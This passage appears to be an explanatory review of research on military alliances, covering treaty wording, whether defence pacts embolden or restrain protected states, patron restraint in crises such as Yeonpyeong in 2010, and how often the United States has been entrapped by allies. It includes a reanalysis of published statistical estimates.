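The Philippines feared abandonment and pressed for firmer terms. American military chiefs saw little need for a new treaty, since a 1947 agreement already gave them bases. Manila got the treaty in 1951, partly by dropping its demands for larger reparations from Japan, but it did not get the guarantee it wanted. As this case shows, weaker states also bargain over the terms of an alliance.

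Leppo expected the same fears to appear across two-member defence pacts in force since 1945. He predicted that a weak state would ask an unreliable patron for precise wording that leaves little room for reinterpretation. A patron would ask an unreliable protégé for military integration, such as bases, joint planning or a shared command, to make it harder for the protégé to act alone. Leppo scored each state's reliability from its past alliance violations, involvement in conflicts, political stability and similarity to its partner.

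In the results, precision rises with the patron's reliability until roughly the 43rd percentile, then falls. Leppo suggests that less reliable patrons have to win a protégé's trust with precise terms, which could explain the fall but not why the least reliable patrons offer some of the vaguest treaties. Perhaps a patron that doubts it will keep a promise avoids making a precise one. Integration falls as protégés become more reliable, as expected, but rises again above about the 85th percentile. At that point the allies may be integrating their forces to fight better rather than to keep one of them under control.

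These findings rest on rough measurements. Leppo's record of broken alliances stops in 1944, just before the period the study covers. The precision score depends on whether a treaty specifies details such as a target, a location and a duration, and does not measure whether help is automatic. Leppo cites the 1951 Philippine treaty as an example of high precision, although it contains the same "constitutional processes" wording that Benson treats as ambiguous.

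### When a reckless ally loses its claim to help

Many defence pacts have no clause that excuses a member whose ally provoked the war. Rubin asks whether that member may still be morally justified in refusing to fight. He argues that breaking a defence promise can sometimes be justified. Suppose China credibly threatened South Korea with nuclear destruction if it joined an American war in which its help would hardly matter. Keeping the promise would put 52 million people at risk for almost no benefit. But he doesn't think states may break such promises whenever they like, since most governments accept that they have some duties to one another even in war.

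Rubin's own position, which he calls the Moderate View, is that an ally may stay out of a war if it meets two conditions. It must reasonably believe that its partner is very likely to entrap it soon, and it must have made its concerns clear in good faith without changing the partner's course. Rubin imagines an ultranationalist Greek government that plans to provoke the Turkish navy into attacking a drillship, to draw France into a war over Cyprus. If the French president protests and the Greek government carries on, France may stay out, even though it signed a defence pact with Greece in 2021.

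Rubin gives two reasons. First, Greece would be exploiting France's promise for a purpose France never accepted, so it would forfeit its claim to help until it stopped. Second, allies who knew this rule in advance would have less reason to attempt entrapment. As an example, he imagines Beijing warning North Korea that Pyongyang would fight alone if it provoked a war to unify the peninsula.

The forfeiture argument is stronger, though it depends on treating Greece as a single wrongdoer when many of the people left undefended might have opposed the plan. The prevention argument works only if the threat to stay out is believable. China might well fight to keep American troops away from its border whatever it had told Pyongyang, and Pyongyang would know that. A government looking for an excuse to stay out could also describe almost any firmness by its ally as entrapment. Rubin's demand for objective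 evidence and a real warning makes this harder, but the government would still be judging its own case.

### What an escape clause costs

Chiba and colleagues accept that limits weaken deterrence. The American promise to resist communist aggression, for instance, did nothing to deter India from attacking Pakistan. A non-provocation clause has a different drawback, because an adversary that can make its victim look like the aggressor may expect the victim's allies to stay out. Ambiguity seems to have a drawback too, since in Benson's statistics only pacts triggered by an outsider's attack were associated with fewer attacks.

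A treaty's wording can also matter after an attack, mainly to a patron that worries more about its reputation than about losing the protégé. Chiba and colleagues doubt that many voters know a treaty's text in peacetime, but they expect opposition politicians to use the text against a leader once an ally is in trouble.

Treaty wording also affects how scholars judge an ally's record. Brett Ashley Leeds found in 2003 that democracies were less likely than other states to break their alliance promises in wartime. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found the opposite a year later. Leeds counted only wars that the treaties covered, while Gartzke and Gleditsch, in their main analysis, counted any war involving an ally. Chiba and colleagues think democracies do keep their promises more often, but partly because they make narrower ones. A good record therefore doesn't prove that treaties change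 what governments do, because a careful government mostly promises to join wars it would be willing to fight anyway.

A legal excuse may not satisfy the ally that needed help. Rubin mentions Armenia, whose five partners in a Russian-led defence pact did not help it in its 2020 war with Azerbaijan. Vladimir Putin said at the time that the pact did not apply because the fighting was not on Armenian territory. In 2022 Azerbaijani forces attacked Armenia itself, and its allies still sent no troops. Armenia froze its participation in the pact in 2024.

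## Whether protected states start more disputes

Political scientists have tested whether promises of protection make allies bolder by comparing states with and without defence pacts over nearly two centuries. Most find no general tendency for protected states to start more disputes. The main exception is states that already want something from another country and have an unconditional promise of help.

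### How researchers count disputes

The basic unit is one state's conduct towards another in a single year. France and Spain in 1900 make two observations, one for whether France started a militarized dispute with Spain and one for whether Spain started one with France. Researchers record the alliances of both the possible challenger and the possible target. If challengers start fewer disputes with states that have defenders, the pacts may be deterring them, and if states that have defenders start more disputes themselves, the pacts may be emboldening those states.

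*Ally provocateur*, by Benson, Bentley and Ray, uses 188,326 observations of pairs of states from 1816 to 2000. A dispute began in only 2,199 of them, or 1.2 per cent. The sample includes only neighbours, which can be up to 400 miles apart by sea, and pairs with at least one major power. The share would be lower if it also included pairs such as Bolivia and Nepal. The statistical model accounts for other factors that affect the risk of a dispute: whether the two states are neighbours, how evenly matched they are, whether both are democracies, how similar their alliances are and how long they have been at peace.

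A state counts as starting a dispute only if it was on the originating side on the first day. Allies that join later are excluded, which distinguishes starting a dispute from following a partner into one. But this rule misses one kind of emboldenment, in which a protected state refuses every compromise until its frustrated neighbour sends warships. The neighbour is then recorded as having started the dispute.

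### Defence pacts as a single category

Brett Ashley Leeds ran the first major test using the ATOP treaty data in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003), which covers 1816 to 1944. She found that states started fewer disputes with targets whose allies had promised to defend them. States started more disputes when a partner had promised to join an attack or another state had promised to stay neutral.

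That article left open whether a promise of defence makes the protected state more aggressive. Jesse Johnson and Leeds took up this question in *Defense Pacts: A Prescription for Peace?*, using data up to 2001. According to Rice University's *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011), they found that outsiders attacked members of defence pacts less often and members were no more likely than other states to attack.

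Johnson and Leeds tried to count only the pacts that could affect a particular dispute. They dropped secret pacts, since a promise that the challenger doesn't know about can't deter it. If only one member had promised help, they counted the pact only for the member that could expect to receive it. They also dropped pacts that didn't apply to the challenger, such as the American promise to Pakistan when the challenger was India.

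Leeds applied the result to Georgia, which hoped to join NATO. Some analysts worried that an American commitment would encourage Georgia to behave aggressively towards Russia. Leeds answered that this is not the most common pattern, and that a commitment should make war between Georgia and Russia less likely. But the general pattern may be a poor guide to Georgia, because its government wanted to recover two breakaway regions that Russia supported, and most members of defence pacts in most years have no such ambition. In a 2024 article for Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, Leeds described the evidence that pacts make their members more aggressive as "at best mixed".

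Benson raised a different doubt in his 2011 article. When he extended Leeds's categories to the year 2000, defence pacts no longer had a clear deterrent effect. Johnson and Leeds did find one over almost the same period, perhaps because they had removed the pacts that didn't apply. Benson then replaced Leeds's categories with his own, which sort promises by aim and trigger. His main estimates give the chance that a dispute begins in a given year:

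| Type of promise | Who starts the dispute | Without the promise | With the promise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To help force a change, whoever begins the conflict | The state holding the promise | 0.63% | 2.2% | +249% |
| To help only if an outsider attacks | An outsider, against the holder | 0.63% | 0.52% | −18% |
| To help protect what the holder has, with no attack required first | An outsider, against the holder | 0.63% | About 0.79% | +25% |
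| To help perhaps | An outsider, against the holder | 0.63% | No clear difference | – |

The 249 per cent figure is by far the largest here, but it is weak evidence of moral hazard. It comes from 33 promises to join an attack, like the 1939 Pact of Steel between Germany and Italy, and a partner that has made such a promise is hardly entrapped when the attack comes. States that already plan to use force also have the most reason to sign such pacts, so their plans may explain both the pacts and the disputes that follow.

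The 18 per cent reduction is modest, or eleven fewer disputes for every 10,000 observations. It is also somewhat fragile, as Benson reports that it does not always hold when he leaves out the variables for distance and for similarity between the two states' alliances. It does hold when he removes the 300 most influential observations from a version of his data ending in 1944. The effect is stronger for minor powers with a major power as patron. For them, the yearly chance that an outsider starts a violent dispute falls from 0.51 to 0.31 per cent. Ambiguous promises to minor powers are associated with fewer non-violent disputes, such as threats, but not with fewer violent ones.

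Leeds's earlier result for offensive pacts lost statistical significance when Benson removed 215 of her 69,730 observations. More than a third of those removed were from 1939 to 1944. The data contain so few disputes that a single large war can produce an apparently general pattern.

### Why the average could hide emboldenment

Benson's 2011 article tested whether outsiders attack states with defensive promises. In 2013, Benson, Bentley and Ray examined whether those states attack others, which the 2011 article had not tested. They thought Johnson and Leeds had found no moral hazard because the earlier study combined conditional and unconditional promises, although only unconditional promises let an ally strike first and still expect help. In the 2013 data, conditional promises make up about 89 per cent of the defensive promises that possible challengers held, so the other 11 per cent could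 have a large effect without changing the average much.

They also expected a promise to embolden only revisionist states, which want more than they now hold. A state content with its borders gains nothing by using its patron's army to move them. They therefore separated the two groups, counting a state as revisionist towards another if it had publicly said it wanted to change the other's territory, government or policy, or another aspect of the status quo.

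One more step kept offensive pacts from distorting the result. Possible challengers held an unconditional defensive promise in 13,238 observations, but in 2,785 of these they also had a promise of help in forcing a change. Benson, Bentley and Ray did not count these as cases of unconditional protection. The remaining observations show how often states started disputes:

| Possible challenger | With an unconditional defensive promise | Without one |
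|---|---|---|
| Revisionist | 109 of 159 (69%) | 1,505 of 3,067 (49%) |
| Not revisionist | 21 of 10,294 (0.2%) | 564 of 174,806 (0.3%) |
| Both groups together | 130 of 10,453 (1.2%) | 2,069 of 177,873 (1.2%) |

The bottom row supports the argument about averages. The promise seems to make no difference when the two groups are combined, but separating them shows a gap of about 20 percentage points among revisionist states and a small difference in the opposite direction among the rest.

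These are raw counts, which could reflect other differences between the states. The full statistical model allows for those differences, but the article reports its results confusingly. Benson and colleagues call the effect "dramatic", but it is a rise of only about a third of a percentage point. They put the chance that a revisionist state starts a dispute at 32.13 per cent with no alliance, 32.23 per cent with a conditional promise and 32.49 per cent with an unconditional one.

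The percentages appear to be wrong. They match the sum of several separate effects, each calculated for an average pair of states with a 0.3 per cent risk of a dispute. The effects can't be added this way, because the same influence changes a very small risk by much less than it changes a risk of one in three. In a logit model like this one, effects add up on the scale of the logarithm of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't).

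The correct comparison can be calculated from the model's published coefficients. For a revisionist state, an unconditional promise adds 0.87 − 0.24 = 0.63 to the log-odds, multiplying the odds by e^0.63, or about 1.9. A conditional promise multiplies them by about 1.1. Benson and colleagues give a probability of 32 per cent for a revisionist state with no alliance, which would rise to about 35 per cent with a conditional promise and 47 per cent with an unconditional one. The estimated effect of an unconditional promise is therefore about 15 percentage points, close to the gap in the raw counts and much larger than the article's own percentages suggest.

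It is unclear whether the promise causes this. The measure of revisionism comes from the Correlates of War project, which codes it for states that take part in disputes. This probably explains why revisionist states started a dispute in half of their observations, while other states did so in about one in 300. A state that resented its neighbour for decades without threatening it might never be coded as revisionist. The comparison is therefore better evidence of which side moved first in an existing quarrel than of whether a promise turned a grievance into a quarrel.

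The promise might also affect which states count as revisionist. A government that feels sure of its patron may publicly make demands it previously kept to itself. It would then move into the revisionist group, so comparing states within each group would miss part of the promise's effect.

The number of cases is also small. If the 159 observations of revisionist states with unconditional promises had produced disputes at the same rate as observations of revisionist states without them, there would have been about 78 disputes rather than 109. The case for emboldenment rests on those 31 additional disputes, spread over 185 years. In the model without other variables, the promise makes a statistically significant difference for revisionist states. For the full model, the article reports a test of revisionism and the promise combined, and revisionism alone would probably make that result significant.

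Benson, Bentley and Ray also explain why a patron might knowingly give an unconditional promise to a revisionist state. The patron may expect an attack, in which case a dispute was already likely. Or it may sympathise with its ally's aims, in which case its help would be deliberate support for them rather than an unintended effect of the promise.

### Having an alliance or signing one

*Do Alliances Really Deter* (Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers 2015) is the most direct challenge to the finding that defence pacts deter attacks. It tests whether conflict falls after a state signs an alliance, rather than whether states with alliances have fewer conflicts. Each observation covers ten years. Some states form an alliance in the fifth year and others don't, and the researchers compare how often conflict occurred before and after that point.

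Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* reports that new alliances were associated with more disputes and wars before 1945. In the nuclear era, they were associated with fewer disputes, but not fewer wars. Kenwick and colleagues interpret most of these findings as support for the steps-to-war theory, in which a new alliance alarms the other side and prompts a response that makes both sides less safe.

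In *Theory, data, and deterrence*, Leeds and Johnson (2017) replied that their finding holds under many of the changes Kenwick and colleagues made. One change reverses it, but Leeds and Johnson argue that this change is suited to testing the steps-to-war theory, not deterrence. They add that defence pacts could deter attacks even if parts of that theory are correct.

The two methods give different weight to old alliances. A pact that kept the peace for forty years would add forty quiet years to a yearly study, but a before-and-after comparison would mainly use the years just after it was signed. Those years are useful for judging whether signing a treaty is dangerous, but less useful for judging whether a state should keep a treaty it already has. We can learn little about emboldenment from either method in this exchange, because both sides were arguing about how adversaries react.

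In *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?*, James Morrow reanalysed the data from both sides of the debate. He first used a formal model to work out when an alliance should deter or provoke, and concluded that both sides had included cases that can't distinguish the two effects. The remaining evidence suggests that alliances provoke only when the opposing states have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter when they do. Perhaps a pact doesn't surprise an established enemy but alarms a state that had not expected trouble. Morrow calls his evidence suggestive, which seems right because the result depends heavily on which cases are left out.

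The political scientist Miles Williams cites Seung-Whan Choi's *Do Alliances Deter War?* (2025) as a further attempt to settle the question, and he expects more to follow. In *Alliances and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, Williams examines data from 1816 to 2014 and finds no significant sign that defensive alliances deter attacks on their members, provoke such attacks, or make members more likely to start conflicts.

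Williams doesn't treat this as proof that alliances have no effect. His measure only records whether a state has a defence pact with anyone other than its opponent, so it would count Pakistan as protected against India. He thinks this crude measure probably explains his result, and points to the stricter rules that Johnson and Leeds used. He also suspects that alliances may deter in some circumstances and provoke in others, which could leave an average effect close to zero. To his credit, he reports the result he got and doesn't adjust the model to find a more interesting one.

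Other research examines what patrons do after signing a treaty. Lee (2025), in *From deterrence to emboldening*, a University of Illinois dissertation, records seven kinds of peacetime support between 1945 and 2023, including military aid, joint exercises and bases. Lee argues that strong support emboldens protégés, but that bases and an integrated command restrain them by giving the patron more control. Lee also argues that protégés that receive little more than regular meetings will doubt that help is coming and start fewer disputes. If Lee is right, two states with identical treaties could behave quite differently, and studies of treaty texts alone would miss the difference.

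### Larger demands under nuclear protection

A nuclear umbrella is a nuclear-armed state's promise to defend an ally that has no nuclear weapons. If certainty of help emboldens allies, the effect should appear among states under these umbrellas. In *The Unforeseen Consequences of Extended Deterrence*, Narang and Mehta (2019) examined how states behaved in crises from 1950 to 2000. They found no evidence that nuclear protection raised the risk of war, or even of smaller clashes in which both sides used violence.

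Narang and Mehta did find that states facing a protected opponent offered it larger concessions, apparently to avoid a damaging fight. The worked example with the divided territory predicts this, since help that was sure to come moved the border there without a war. They conclude that the moral hazard is real but affects who gets what rather than how often wars occur.

Their finding changes how one should read studies of disputes, because data on militarized disputes omit cases in which a protégé demands more and gets it without a threat or a shot. A study could therefore correctly find that protected states start no more disputes than other states, even if the patron's promise was helping them take advantage of their neighbours. That outcome is good for a patron that worries only about having to fight, but bad for the neighbours, who may eventually look for a patron of their own.

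### Which states get a promise

Every study here compares states that have alliances with states that don't, or don't yet, and governments don't form alliances at random. A state in danger has more reason to seek a protector, so protected states may suffer more attacks even if protection helps them. Britain signed its treaty with Poland, which Benson classes as an unconditional defensive promise, a week before the German invasion. The treaty didn't cause the invasion, but such cases help explain why outsiders seem to attack states with these promises 25 per cent more often.

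An alliance can also look like the cause of a dispute that a government planned before it had the ally. For example, a government that plans to seize territory may look for an ally first.

Patrons also choose which states to protect, and their choices can hide emboldenment altogether. Suppose that, without a patron, cautious states start a dispute in 2 per cent of years and reckless ones in 10 per cent, and that a promise of protection raises either rate by half. If patrons protect only the cautious states, protected states will start disputes in 3 per cent of years and unprotected ones in 10 per cent. A researcher who can't observe recklessness would conclude that protection makes states more peaceful, even though it made every protected state more likely to start disputes.

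There is good evidence that patrons do choose in this way. In her Columbia University dissertation, *Absolute Alliances*, Rapp-Hooper (2015) argues that nuclear guarantees form only when patron and protégé share at least one enemy and neither has an enemy that the other doesn't. Her statistical tests and case studies, which include the American decision to refuse Israel a formal guarantee, largely support this. An ally with enemies of its own is the most likely to use a guarantee in quarrels that its patron would rather avoid. If such states rarely receive nuclear guarantees, the peaceful record that Narang and Mehta found partly reflects which states patrons chose to protect.

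Patrons can also accept a risky partner but offer it less. In *The Patron's Dilemma*, a talk about a co-authored book, Mehta (2023) argues that nuclear patrons deliberately limit their obligations so that allies remain uncertain and act with more restraint. Other alliances never form. Many treaty negotiations failed, according to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Paul Poast's book *Arguing About Alliances*. On Poast's account, failure is likely when the parties disagree about whom to fight and how, especially if they have attractive alternatives. A state whose war plans alarm a potential patron may therefore appear in the data only as a state without an ally.

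Statistical controls can account for distance or military strength, but not for a government's private intentions. Kenwick and colleagues compare each state with its own past, which removes the effect of fixed differences between states. This doesn't explain why a state signed an alliance in a given year, and they accept that their results can't establish cause and effect. Campbell (2019), then a doctoral candidate, tried to solve the problem by estimating alliance formation and the start of conflicts together, and found that alliances neither deterred nor provoked aggression. His method suits the problem better than an ordinary yearly comparison, but it still relies on assumptions about how the unobserved causes of alliance and conflict are related.

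The best-supported finding is that defence pacts, taken as a group, are not associated with more aggression by their members. Johnson and Leeds, Williams and Campbell all reached it by different methods, and the combined counts of Benson, Bentley and Ray also show it. The deterrent effect is less certain. The evidence for it is most convincing for weak states that have a powerful patron and a promise limited to outside attack. In other cases, the result depends on which pacts and years a researcher includes. Unconditional promises plausibly embolden revisionist states, and by more than the published percentages imply, but the evidence is too weak to base a policy on because it consists of 31 disputes and a measure of ambition taken from the disputes themselves.

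Even the best-supported finding applies only to alliances that governments have been willing to sign. A patron can't assume that a state other governments have turned down will behave like earlier allies. Some NATO members faced this problem when they considered a guarantee for Georgia.

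## Whether strong allies hold weak ones back in crises

Protected states may start few disputes partly because their patrons stop them. Moral hazard should make a protected state bolder, but writers on restraint expect the state to do as its patron asks for fear of losing the patron's help. The two predictions conflict most in a crisis, when a government has little time to decide and its next move could start a war.

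### How patrons hold allies back

A patron that fears entrapment has a reason to restrain its ally. *The restraint effect of alliances on military responses during crises* (Hwang, 2025) identifies two others. A patron may not want its ally to use its strength against the wrong enemy, as when Britain and the United States tried to keep Pakistan, their partner against the Communist bloc, from fighting India. Or it may want to preserve a regional order that suits it.

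The mildest way for a patron to restrain an ally is to mediate, and allies are among the most active mediators in international disputes. A patron can also criticise its ally in public or impose sanctions, as China did after North Korea's sixth nuclear test in 2017. When the stakes are high, a patron can threaten abandonment. Hwang notes that a patron that values the alliance highly may be unwilling to go that far, and may settle for condemnation or limited sanctions.

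Pressman concludes in *Warring Friends* that a powerful ally has to use its resources, not just argue, to restrain a weaker one. He looks at six American attempts to restrain Israel and counts three successes, in 1973, 1977 and 1991. The failures include the 1967 war and the 1982 invasion of Lebanon. In the 1991 Gulf War, Washington feared that Israeli retaliation against Iraq would break up its coalition, so it offered Israel inducements and threatened penalties. Suez fits the same pattern, since financial pressure moved Britain after American objections had failed.

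Pressman argues that a patron makes this effort when its ally hasn't deceived it, its own leaders agree, and the effort serves its most important security aims. It may also have to offer the ally another way to deal with the threat. His cases are better evidence of what makes restraint work than of how often it works, since he chose episodes in which somebody tried it. They also include the relationship between the United States and Israel, which most statistical studies leave out because the two countries have no formal defence pact.

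### Alliances made to control an ally

Some patrons sign a treaty partly to gain control over a partner they distrust. Cha (2009) argues in *Powerplay* that this is why the United States made separate alliances with South Korea, Taiwan and Japan instead of building an Asian NATO. Syngman Rhee talked openly of marching north, and Chiang Kai-shek paid for guerrillas in Burma who raided China. American leaders believed in the domino theory, which held that one country's fall to communism would bring down its neighbours, so they expected to have to rescue both men even if they kept their distance. They decided to bind both men closely to the United States and make them dependent on it.

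By Snyder's reasoning, this looks like a mistake, since a patron that can't risk abandoning its ally has little left to threaten it with. Cha's evidence suggests that such a patron can still withhold particular kinds of aid. In the Carnegie Council's *Powerplay* (2016), a talk about his later book, he describes Eisenhower refusing to approve a shipment of planes until Chiang promised to stop funding the guerrillas. Eisenhower could hold back the planes without abandoning Taiwan. Cha says that such pressure worked sometimes but not always.

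In South Korea the United States had a more direct means of control. Rhee had put his forces under General Douglas MacArthur in July 1950, and after the armistice they stayed under the American general who led the United Nations Command. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), this arrangement was supposed to ease American fears that Seoul would start a war.

Cha's book *Powerplay* explains why Washington preferred to deal with each ally separately. A great power in a large alliance has to consult and compromise, which dilutes its influence over any one member. Small states trying to control a great power therefore have an interest in a large alliance. The argument is convincing for Korea and Taiwan but explains less about Japan, where Cha accepts that Washington wasn't worried about entrapment. Japan, Australia and New Zealand had also turned down an American proposal for a wider grouping,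 so the bilateral arrangement with Japan wasn't purely an American choice.

### Why a challenged state might take its ally's advice

Songying Fang, Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds turned Pressman's idea into a formal model in *To concede or to resist?* (2014). In the model, a state faces a challenge and has an ally that would prefer it to settle. The ally's advice influences the state if the state values the alliance, because ignoring the advice puts the ally's future support at risk.

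The worked example shows how this could happen. Suppose the adversary demands a tenth of the territory, which would leave the protégé with 0.4. If help is certain, war is worth 0.7 to the protégé, so it resists. Suppose instead that the patron advises the protégé to concede and hints that it may not fight if the protégé refuses. War is then worth 0.2 + 0.5*q*, where *q* is again the probability of help, and the protégé concedes if *q* is below 0.4. If it would also lose 0.2 in aid and goodwill by ignoring the advice, it concedes whenever *q* is below 0.8. A protégé that depends on its patron for more than military help will therefore concede even if it has only fairly slight doubts that the patron will fight.

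Fang and her co-authors tested their argument by looking at whether challenged states in militarized disputes conceded or resisted. They found evidence of restraint in unequal alliances, where one ally is much stronger than the other. Hwang regards the test as preliminary because it did not fully separate the effect of having a powerful ally from that of having any ally. He also points out that many militarized disputes never become crises, and that the first move in a dispute doesn't always call for a response.

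### What states did in 792 crises

Hwang's study uses data from the International Crisis Behavior project, which records a crisis when a government sees a threat to its basic values, has little time to respond and thinks fighting is likely. His 792 observations, from 1918 to 2016, each cover one state in one crisis. He counts a response as military if the state relied mainly on using, threatening or displaying force, and as non-military if it relied on negotiation, mediation, arbitration or other peaceful pressure. He expected military responses to be rarer among weaker states allied with a major power.

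His simple models do not support the idea that strong allies hold weak ones back. States with a defence pact were somewhat less likely to respond militarily, but having a major power as the ally made no clear further difference. This result could be misleading, because alliances also affect which quarrels become crises. If a strong ally deters all but the most determined challengers, the crises that remain will be unusually dangerous, and the ally's restraining effect will be harder to see.

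Hwang therefore built a second dataset of 169,916 yearly observations of pairs of states, 651 of which contain a crisis. He first estimated which pairs would reach a crisis, then took that into account when estimating how the state responded. With this correction, a major-power ally does reduce military responses. He also put states on a three-step scale: no defence pact, a pact without a major power, and a pact with one. The table gives the estimated changes in the chance of a military response.

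| Model | Crisis observations | Effect of a defence pact | Further effect of a major-power ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the correction | 792 | −12.1% | −13.1% |
| With the correction | 651 | −10.8% | −20.5% |

These are large effects, but the evidence for the last column is weak. The term that corrects for selection isn't statistically significant, so it is unclear whether selection distorted the simple models. The second dataset also omits repeat crises within a year and pairs of distant minor powers, which may account for some of the difference. If a model treats the scale's two steps as equal, part of the effect of having any pact will also show up as an effect of having a major-power ally.

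When Hwang divided the data by period, the further effect appeared from 1946 to 1990 but not from 1918 to 1945 or from 1991 to 2011. This agrees with Waltz's view that two superpowers can discipline allies that have nowhere else to go. Hwang thinks the effect could return if rivalry between the United States and China forces states to choose sides. But splitting 651 crises into three periods leaves few in each, so he could easily have missed a real effect outside the Cold War.

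Hwang's data also don't record whether any patron asked for restraint. A protégé might hold back because its patron asked it to, because it doubted that its patron would come to its aid, or because it left the military response to its patron. All three would lower the figure that Hwang measures, but only the first involves a patron actively holding its ally back.

### Yeonpyeong, November 2010

Hwang's main example is the Yeonpyeong crisis of 2010, for which the telephone calls are on record. On 23 November, North Korea fired about 170 shells at the South Korean island, killing two marines and two civilians, according to the Korea Economic Institute (2020). In March, an explosion had sunk a South Korean warship, the Cheonan, killing 46 sailors, and Seoul blamed a North Korean submarine. President Lee Myung-bak was under heavy pressure to hit back.

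Robert Gates, then the American defence secretary, wrote in his memoir that South Korea's original plans to respond, which involved aircraft as well as artillery, were "disproportionately aggressive", according to Business Insider's *Robert Gates' Book*. Over several days he, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton repeatedly called their South Korean counterparts. In the end, Gates wrote, South Korea returned fire only at the batteries that had shelled the island. He believed China was also pressing North Korea to calm down.

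The United States seems to have restrained Seoul while increasing its support. Within days the aircraft carrier George Washington was exercising with the South Korean navy in the Yellow Sea, according to RANE's *South Korea's Tougher Approach to North Korean Provocations* (2010). Such a show of support can itself restrain an ally, because a government that has just received an American carrier has less need to prove its resolve with an air strike. Snyder, by contrast, thought that restraint depends on threatening to withhold support.

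Gates had an interest in telling the story this way, and other evidence complicates it. South Korean guns on the island fired back the same afternoon, so days of calls can't explain that first reply, though the calls may have prevented a heavier one later. Lee's former press secretary says Lee ordered an air strike during the bombardment, but officers did not carry it out because they feared escalation, according to NK News' *President Lee ordered airstrike after Yeonpyeong*. Some experts doubt this account. If it is true, South Korea's own officers were responsible for at least part of the restraint.

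The case also shows a limit of Hwang's measure. Returning artillery fire is a military response, so a yes-or-no variable would put it in the same category as the air strikes South Korea didn't launch. Patrons may often make a response smaller, and Hwang's figures wouldn't show that.

### Fewer disputes, but more dangerous ones

A patron may have trouble restraining an ally that trusts it completely. This underlies what Johnson and Wolford (2023), in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, call the deterrence-escalation tradeoff. A firm alliance discourages challenges, but a target that is challenged anyway expects help and is less willing to compromise. Smith's model of alliance formation has the same implication.

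Johnson and Wolford think the danger is smaller than it looks, because challengers mostly target states whose allies seem unreliable. A target that shares these doubts about its ally will make concessions, which keeps the dispute from growing. In the worked example, when the probability of help is below 0.4, the protégé will hand over a tenth of the territory, and an adversary that knows this will ask for it.

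Johnson and Wolford tested the argument on disputes from 1816 to 2000, treating an alliance as less reliable if the ally's military strength had recently changed greatly. A state that has grown much stronger or weaker may no longer want the alliance on the old terms, and such changes are among the best predictors of broken promises in wartime. As expected, states with less reliable allies faced more disputes, and those disputes were less likely to escalate. The measure is indirect, however, since a patron may double its army and remain loyal. A state that attacks a target with a reliable ally is also likely to be unusually determined, which could cause escalation whatever the target does. Johnson and Wolford estimated the start and the escalation of disputes together, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

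The argument requires the target to know at least as much as the challenger about whether the ally will intervene. If the target is more confident of the ally's help than the challenger is, doubt about the alliance can cause war rather than prevent it.

Hwang found fewer military responses among states with defence pacts, while Johnson and Wolford found more escalation among states with reliable ones. These results are compatible because Hwang compared states with and without pacts, whereas Johnson and Wolford compared firmer alliances with weaker ones. Hwang also cites evidence that stronger allies break their promises more often, and thinks weak states comply to keep their allies' support. Some of the restraint he measured may therefore come from fear of abandonment.

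### How one promise can embolden and restrain

Strong allies often embolden weak ones at one time and restrain them at another. A patron's promise of help can lead its protégé to press its claims harder for years, and the patron may then persuade it to back down when a crisis comes. Suppose a state without a patron enters ten crises over a generation and uses force in six, while with a patron it enters twelve and still uses force in six. A researcher counting crises would find emboldenment, one measuring the share that turned violent would find restraint, and one counting uses of force would find no effect.

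Whether an alliance emboldens or restrains a weak state also depends on the allies themselves. A protégé with ambitions of its own has more to gain from a promise of help, and a patron that supplies the protégé's fuel and aircraft has more ways to stop it. Patrons try hardest to restrain the allies they trust least. If they succeed, the emboldening effect of their promises will look smaller than it is. If they only partly succeed, restraint will look ineffective, because the states they restrain most will still be among the most aggressive.

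Restraining an ally can also tempt its adversary to attack. The Korea Economic Institute judges that North Korea can carry out small attacks on the South "apparently at will". Such attacks are safer for Pyongyang if it expects Washington to limit Seoul's reply. When Lee gave a stern televised speech six days after the shelling, RANE was already asking whether South Korea would be more prepared to strike back next time.

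## How often allies have been dragged into war or deserted

Dispute data record who fought whom, but not why a patron joined a war. To learn whether allies have dragged their patrons into wars, researchers have to examine each war and ask what the patron would have done without the ally. Most of this work concerns the United States.

### American conflicts since 1948

Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, examined every American military conflict since 1948 to see how far formal alliance commitments had driven American involvement. The United States had more than 60 allies over those 65 years, and he found five episodes that might count as entanglement: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo in the 1990s.

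He doubts even these cases, arguing that in each one the United States had other important reasons to get involved, or it limited its help, or the alliance kept the conflict from growing. In most of the other wars they fought together, the United States and its allies wanted the same thing, and Washington often had to persuade reluctant allies to join.

Beckley also found at least four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which the United States restrained an ally, broke a commitment or did both. The real number is probably higher, because his sample includes only conflicts. It would leave out a crisis that ended quietly because Washington held an ally back.

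Beckley's explanation is that a superpower has many ways to avoid being dragged into its allies' wars. It can write loopholes into its treaties, sidestep promises that become too burdensome, and use firm commitments to deter adversaries and restrain allies. It can also have dozens of allies, some of which will usually want caution when others want action. Where the United States has overreached, Beckley blames what Richard Betts calls "self-entrapment", American leaders' habit of defining their interests too broadly and exaggerating threats. These options would not have helped Germany in 1914, which had one major ally it dared not lose, so the finding may not apply to weaker patrons.

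Counting episodes also gives Vietnam the same weight as a standoff in the Taiwan Strait. *Entangling and Enabling Alliances*, in The American Conservative, quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who accepted that alliances don't explain American overcommitment in general but called Vietnam "a pretty big exception". More than 58,000 Americans died there. If an alliance obligation contributes to one war on that scale in 65 years, entrapment is still a serious danger, even though it is rare.

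Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) reviewed the existing research for RAND in *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* They concluded that entanglement contributed to American involvement in the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya and in two smaller conflicts in the Taiwan Strait, though it was never the only cause. Their list differs from Beckley's, and they used a wider definition that includes cases where Washington fought to protect its reputation or adopted an ally's interests as its own. The United States had no defence pact with South Korea when the North invaded in 1950, so a study that counted only formal obligations would miss the Korean War.

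Priebe and colleagues report that scholars have found no American case of entrapment. But Priebe and colleagues count a war as entrapment only if an American commitment had emboldened the ally to act aggressively. This excludes what Onea calls classic entrapment, in which the ally expects to be refused help and sets out to overcome the refusal.

### Why a patron might see it coming

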